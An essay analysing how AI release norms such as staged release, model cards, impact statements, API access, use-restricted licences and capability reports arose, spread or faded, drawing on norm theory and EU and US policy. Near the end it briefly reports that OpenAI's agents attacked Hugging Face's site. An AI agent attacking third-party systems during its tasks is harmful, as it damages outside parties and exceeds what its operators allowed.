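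At the beginning of December, none of these proposals was law. The accord that company leaders signed in September covered their own controls and audits, but not how early users are chosen. Security teams still apply to Anthropic for Mythos and to OpenAI for Daybreak, and neither company mentions a government role in its published access rules. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind a refusal, so a rejected applicant cannot know whether an official influenced the decision.

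## Who set the norms, and why some lasted

Governments were late to address how AI models should be released. Researchers and companies started all six norms in the table below. The norms differ in how burdensome they are to follow and in who could enforce them. McDuff and colleagues date the idea of use-restricted licences to 2018, and cite a paper by Danish Contractor, one of their co-authors, that developed it in detail.

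| Norm | First proposer | Who could enforce it | Cost to the developer | Commercial value | Could one defector undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights in stages | OpenAI, 2019 | Only the developer itself | Months of delay | Little, apart from publicity | Yes, by publishing a similar model |
| Model cards | Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google | Hugging Face, government buyers, the EU | Under an hour, or far more with tests on each group | Some, because buyers ask for them | No |
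| Impact statements | Hecht and colleagues, 2018 | Conference organisers | Usually under two hours | None | No |
| Access through an interface | Brundage and colleagues, as an idea; OpenAI put it into practice in 2020 | The developer, and in 2026 the US government | Computers, staff and lost customers | High | Partly, by publishing comparable weights |
| Use-restricted licences | Contractor and others, from 2018 | The licensor, or a site that hosts models | Little, though some users avoid unfamiliar terms | Low for bans on misuse, higher for clauses against rivals | Only for one model, by relabelling a copy |
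| Reports on dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, 2023 | Nobody at first; California and the EU from 2026 | Expensive tests and perhaps a later launch | Some reassurance for customers | No, but rivals who skip the tests may launch sooner |

The last column matters most for norms meant to keep something out of circulation. A bad model card doesn't make other cards less useful, but two graduate students could end the wait for GPT-2. A leak does the same damage as a defection. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later.

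### The people behind the norms

Relatively few people wrote these norms. Policy staff at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed the rules on staged release, access and dangerous capabilities. Researchers who studied bias and other social harms produced model cards and impact statements. BigScience wrote the licence that others copied, and Hugging Face gave cards and licences a place on every model's page. Partnership on AI brought people together to discuss publication. Academics, especially at Stanford and Oxford, contributed studies and proposals.

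Shevlane noticed that different norms attracted different groups. Staged release appealed to people who think the danger of AI lies mainly in its growing abilities. Some of them were also interested in the conference rules, until it became clear that those rules did little to limit the spread of dangerous abilities. The conference rules then drew more interest from people who work on AI ethics.

People also moved between these organisations. Irene Solaiman led the phased release of GPT-2 at OpenAI and later became global public policy director at Hugging Face, according to Innovators Under 35's *Irene Solaiman* (2023). She also sits on Partnership on AI's policy steering committee, according to SCAI's *Irene Solaiman*, a profile on a Singapore government site. Margaret Mitchell, first author of the model card paper, moved from Google to Hugging Face. Jack Clark, who put OpenAI's case to Connor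 Leahy in 2019, later co-founded Anthropic. Shevlane studied OpenAI's release decisions as a doctoral student and was at Google DeepMind when he proposed basing such decisions on tests for dangerous capabilities.

Aaron Gokaslan's path is more surprising. He was one of the two Brown students who published a full-size copy of GPT-2, and five years later he co-authored McDuff and colleagues' case for standardising use-restricted licences. The two positions are compatible, since a developer who uses such a licence still publishes the weights.

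Some of the same people then helped to write the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission chose independent experts to lead four working groups after a call for applicants, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Rishi Bommasani, who had co-written Stanford's 2022 proposal for a review board and the 2024 proposal for safe harbours, was vice-chair of the first working group, on transparency and copyright. He held that role from the first draft (by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) to the last. His group produced the form that brought the model card's headings into EU practice.

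The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Yoshua Bengio as chair of the third group and Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair of the fourth. Both had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks" with Shevlane. Bengio had resigned from the board of *Machine Learning* in 2001 over access to papers. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the second group, later defended California's SB 53 as a way for lawmakers to learn.

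This overlap probably helps explain why the EU's documents look so much like the companies' own. It is weaker evidence of where any particular clause came from, because the AI Act had already fixed much of the content and hundreds of organisations sent comments to the drafters.

### Who had little voice

Solaiman wrote in 2023 that the people most affected by AI systems are rarely in large technology companies. These companies are mostly in Western countries, although they sell products almost everywhere. None of the six norms required a developer to consult outsiders before a release. A NeurIPS author, for example, could describe a paper's effects on society without talking to anybody who might experience them.

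Campaign groups took part in drafting the EU Code but were unhappy with the result. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) protested that the third draft had made risks to fundamental rights optional by moving them to an appendix of risks that companies might consider. The letter also pointed out that, as a result, a company could argue that it need not tell the firms building on its model about a risk it had not selected. A European firm that makes recruitment software might then never learn that the underlying model treats some applicants unfairly.

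### Persuasion and cascades

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a political science paper on how unwritten rules spread between countries, divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper behaviour, try to persuade others, usually through an organisation. Once enough important members of a group have adopted the norm, it cascades, meaning the rest follow quickly because they want to be seen as members in good standing. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

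Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have accepted it. Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink also called some states "critical" because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

The first stage is easy to recognise in AI. OpenAI's policy staff wanted the field to practise caution before it had to, and Leahy was persuaded to hold back his model, though nobody could have forced him to. The idea of critical members also helps explain why staged release got no further. Anyone who could train a copy of GPT-2 was a critical member, including two master's students. A year later only a few organisations could have copied GPT-3, so OpenAI had far fewer people to persuade.

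Frontier safety frameworks come closest to a norm cascade, since they spread from three companies to twelve after the Seoul summit. The companies were acting on a promise to governments, but that fits the theory well enough, because Finnemore and Sikkink thought cascades depended on active pressure, including diplomatic praise and censure. Their rule that a cascade rarely begins before a third of the group has adopted the norm is less useful here. The first three companies were 15% of the Seoul signatories, but they were also the best-known developers of frontier models, so whether they met the threshold depends on who counts as a member of the group.

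Finnemore and Sikkink also offer a way to tell whether a norm exists at all. People who depart from one feel they have to justify themselves. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it was acknowledging a norm against them. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it explained that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. (Having to explain is also the second of the three conditions for a hardened release norm.)

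Impact statements fit this theory badly. Most authors at NeurIPS 2020 wrote one, so judging by numbers the norm was long past its tipping point, yet most papers left the discussion out as soon as it became optional. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against measuring a norm by behaviour alone, and here most authors had obeyed the organisers without coming to believe that a good researcher writes such a statement.

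### Copying when nobody knows the answer

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three processes: coercive, in which governments and other powerful bodies put pressure on organisations; mimetic, in which organisations copy one another; and normative, in which professionals carry shared standards from job to job. They expected copying to be more common when organisations are unsure of their goals or don't understand their technology well.

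AI developers were unsure how to release their work, and some followed what others had done. AI21 Labs thought fears about fake news were overstated, but still published no model larger than OpenAI had. CompVis adopted most of BLOOM's licence, and NAACL based its checklist on NeurIPS's.

Copying also helps explain why so many of these documents have the right headings but little content under them. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model card, but judging its quality takes time and expertise, so a company that wants to look responsible gets much of the benefit from the headings alone. The frontier safety frameworks have the same weakness, since most companies wrote one but few said at what point they would stop.

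There is evidence against this explanation too. In 2022 the large developers all faced the same uncertainty about language models, yet their release policies differed widely. Imitation is also little help in predicting which norm will last, because it fits both the spread of use restrictions and their decline. A developer choosing a licence could copy BLOOM's, which restricts use, or, after January 2025, DeepSeek's MIT licence, which doesn't.

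Professional standards often worked against the new norms. Machine learning researchers had learned to value publication, so those who withheld a model had to overcome that preference before anyone discussed the risks.

### From soft law to hard law

Scholars of international law call a commitment "soft" if it is not fully binding, is vaguely worded, or gives no third party the authority to interpret and apply it. Governments often prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on and easier to change if the rules turn out to be wrong. Soft commitments sometimes harden once the parties have learned which rules work.

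The White House commitments of 2023 were voluntary and imprecise, and they gave no one the power to enforce them. California's SB 53 is binding and the state can sue to enforce it, but it is imprecise on the most important point because each company sets its own thresholds.

Safety frameworks moved almost step by step from voluntary policy to law. They were company policies in 2023, a promise to governments in 2024 and a statute in 2025.

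The health department turned the model card into a detailed requirement for hospital software, then repealed it within two years of its taking effect. Impact statements began as a firm rule and softened after a year. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, it relied on export law, not on Anthropic's promises. However old a norm is, it becomes legally binding only if someone with legal power wants it to, and they may later change their mind.

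Carnegie Endowment (1999) reported on case studies of international agreements in which soft law mostly supplemented binding law, by filling gaps in treaties or adding new norms to them. Few soft agreements stood entirely alone, which complicates the idea that soft law is a step on the way to something else. The EU's Code of Practice also supplements binding law, because it explains how to comply with an Act that already binds companies. The American pledges of 2023 and 2026 had no comparable federal law behind them, which may be one reason they were so vague about checks.

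McDuff and colleagues similarly argue that governments are best placed to deal with a technology's long-term effects, but that developers can use use-restricted licences to fill the gap in the short term. If so, these licences should matter less as laws arrive. The share of Hugging Face models that use them has fallen since early 2024, but developers gave mostly practical reasons for preferring MIT or Apache 2.0, so there is little reason to attribute the decline to new laws.

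### Business interests

A simpler explanation is that norms last when they suit the companies that follow them. The norm developers have kept most firmly is offering models through an interface, which earns them money on every request. OpenAI earned nothing by releasing GPT-2's weights in stages, and that practice survived mainly as staged access to hosted models.

Companies also tended to keep the profitable parts of a norm. OpenAI described GPT-4's dangers at length and kept the model's design secret. Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models but kept the clause aimed at its largest rivals. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it gave up its promise to hold back a model, which could have cost it the most, and offered more reports.

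This explanation is hard to test because one can nearly always find a business reason afterwards. A company that turns away a customer can be said to be protecting its reputation, and one that accepts the customer to be seeking revenue. A fair test needs a practice that clearly costs money and lasts anyway. Anthropic's limits on Mythos come closest. The company has kept the most permissive version of its strongest model from most paying customers since April 2026, and it started before any official ordered it to. But the limits have lasted only eight months, and the publicity about a model too dangerous to sell may have helped the business.

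The business explanation also fits reports on dangerous capabilities poorly. xAI saved itself trouble by launching Grok 4 without one, but published one after researchers at rival companies complained. xAI probably still acted partly out of self-interest, but the complaints had changed what was in its interest.

### Points that every release must pass

Norms may also last because someone controls a point that every release has to pass. Shevlane calls this the "basis for control". OpenAI controlled the computers that ran GPT-3, and conferences controlled peer review. He thought company laboratories had the strongest power over publication in the field because they employ the authors. One of his interviewees imagined a manager saying, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do".

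Shevlane also argues that such control affects which risks people discuss. In his cases, the designers of a norm mostly started with what they could control and then looked for a risk they could address that way, rather than starting with the risk. NeurIPS organisers, for instance, ran a late keyword search for papers on surveillance. That finds papers that mention surveillance, but much computer vision research is useful for building surveillance systems whether or not it mentions them. Similarly, OpenAI's interface let it control how customers used GPT-3 but not the spread of the methods for building such a model.

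He suggests that a blunt rule, such as delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year, might match the real pattern of risk better than careful decisions about individual papers, though it would not be enough by itself. No large developer has adopted such a rule, probably because it would be expensive and look arbitrary.

### Two hard cases

Impact statements shrank even though the conferences that required them had strong control. The big conferences together cover most AI research, whereas OpenAI's interface covers only OpenAI's models. But the organisers could not often reject papers over their impact statements, and they dropped the compulsory statement themselves. They still enforce a checklist, so the norm lasted only to the extent that they were willing to insist on it.

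The number of models with use-restricted licences kept growing, even though nobody controls what people do with downloaded weights and developers earn nothing by banning harassment or disinformation.

These licences lasted partly because keeping them took so little effort. People who adapted Stable Diffusion had to pass on its terms, and most did so by leaving the existing label in place. The original developers had a better reason to use these licences. McDuff and colleagues report that many teams can't afford to have a custom agreement written, so they face a choice between releasing their work without restrictions and not releasing it. One entrepreneur told them that licensing was "not our expertise".

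The lack of a common text may have limited adoption of the licences. McDuff and colleagues sorted the bans in seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their other bans varied. The licence texts survived through inertia, but developers who wanted business users increasingly chose permissive licences for new models, so the share of models with use restrictions fell even as their number rose.

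A norm is more likely to last if it has both business value and a point of control than if it has only one of them. Access through an interface had both from the start, and it is the only one of the six norms that has lasted without losing much of its substance. Reports on dangerous capabilities had neither in 2023, but critics kept them going for two years, until legislators made publication a condition of releasing the largest models.

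### Did the incumbents write the rules for themselves?

The complaint that large companies shaped the rules to suit themselves is most detailed for the EU Code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting in spring 2025 and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, but model developers also had their own workshops. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* mentions these workshops alongside the working groups. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) adds that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

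Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the final text as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", as quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The critics objected to which stakeholders had done most of the designing, though they would not have disagreed with her description.

The companies did not get everything they wanted, though. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Civil society groups then attacked the third draft as too weak, as one would expect if the lobbying had worked, but Meta refused to sign the final version. The charge fits Californian law less well, because SB 53 puts its main duties only on large developers and so burdens the incumbents more than start-ups.

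The strongest recent example is the White House framework for reviewing models before release, which officials showed mainly to large companies. In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while its smaller competitors and their investors and customers have to guess what the rules are.

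The usual defence of developers setting release norms is that nobody else knew enough to write the rules. Solaiman partly supports this. She thinks developers are likely to understand their own systems best, and she noted in 2023 that there was no standards body, or even an obvious convener, for decisions about release. In 2019, a regulator could hardly have been the first to set norms. But Solaiman argues that judging a system's effects takes many kinds of expertise, which one organisation rarely has.

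The reply is therefore most convincing on technical matters, such as how to protect weights from theft or measure a model's hacking ability, and much less convincing on which harms should count or who should bear them. Outsiders have also repeatedly known things that developers did not. Joy Buolamwini and other researchers found the faults in commercial face recognition, and OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents had attacked the site.

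Developers know more about their models than outsiders do partly because they keep information secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld almost everything about how it built GPT-4. A company that creates such a gap in knowledge can't fairly cite it as a reason to exclude others from drafting the norms.

The incumbents did not write every rule. Three of the six norms (model cards, impact statements and use-restricted licences) began as researchers' proposals. The companies' advantage came more from choosing which parts to follow. For example, developers adopted model cards but mostly left out the separate results for different groups of people, which were the cards' main purpose.
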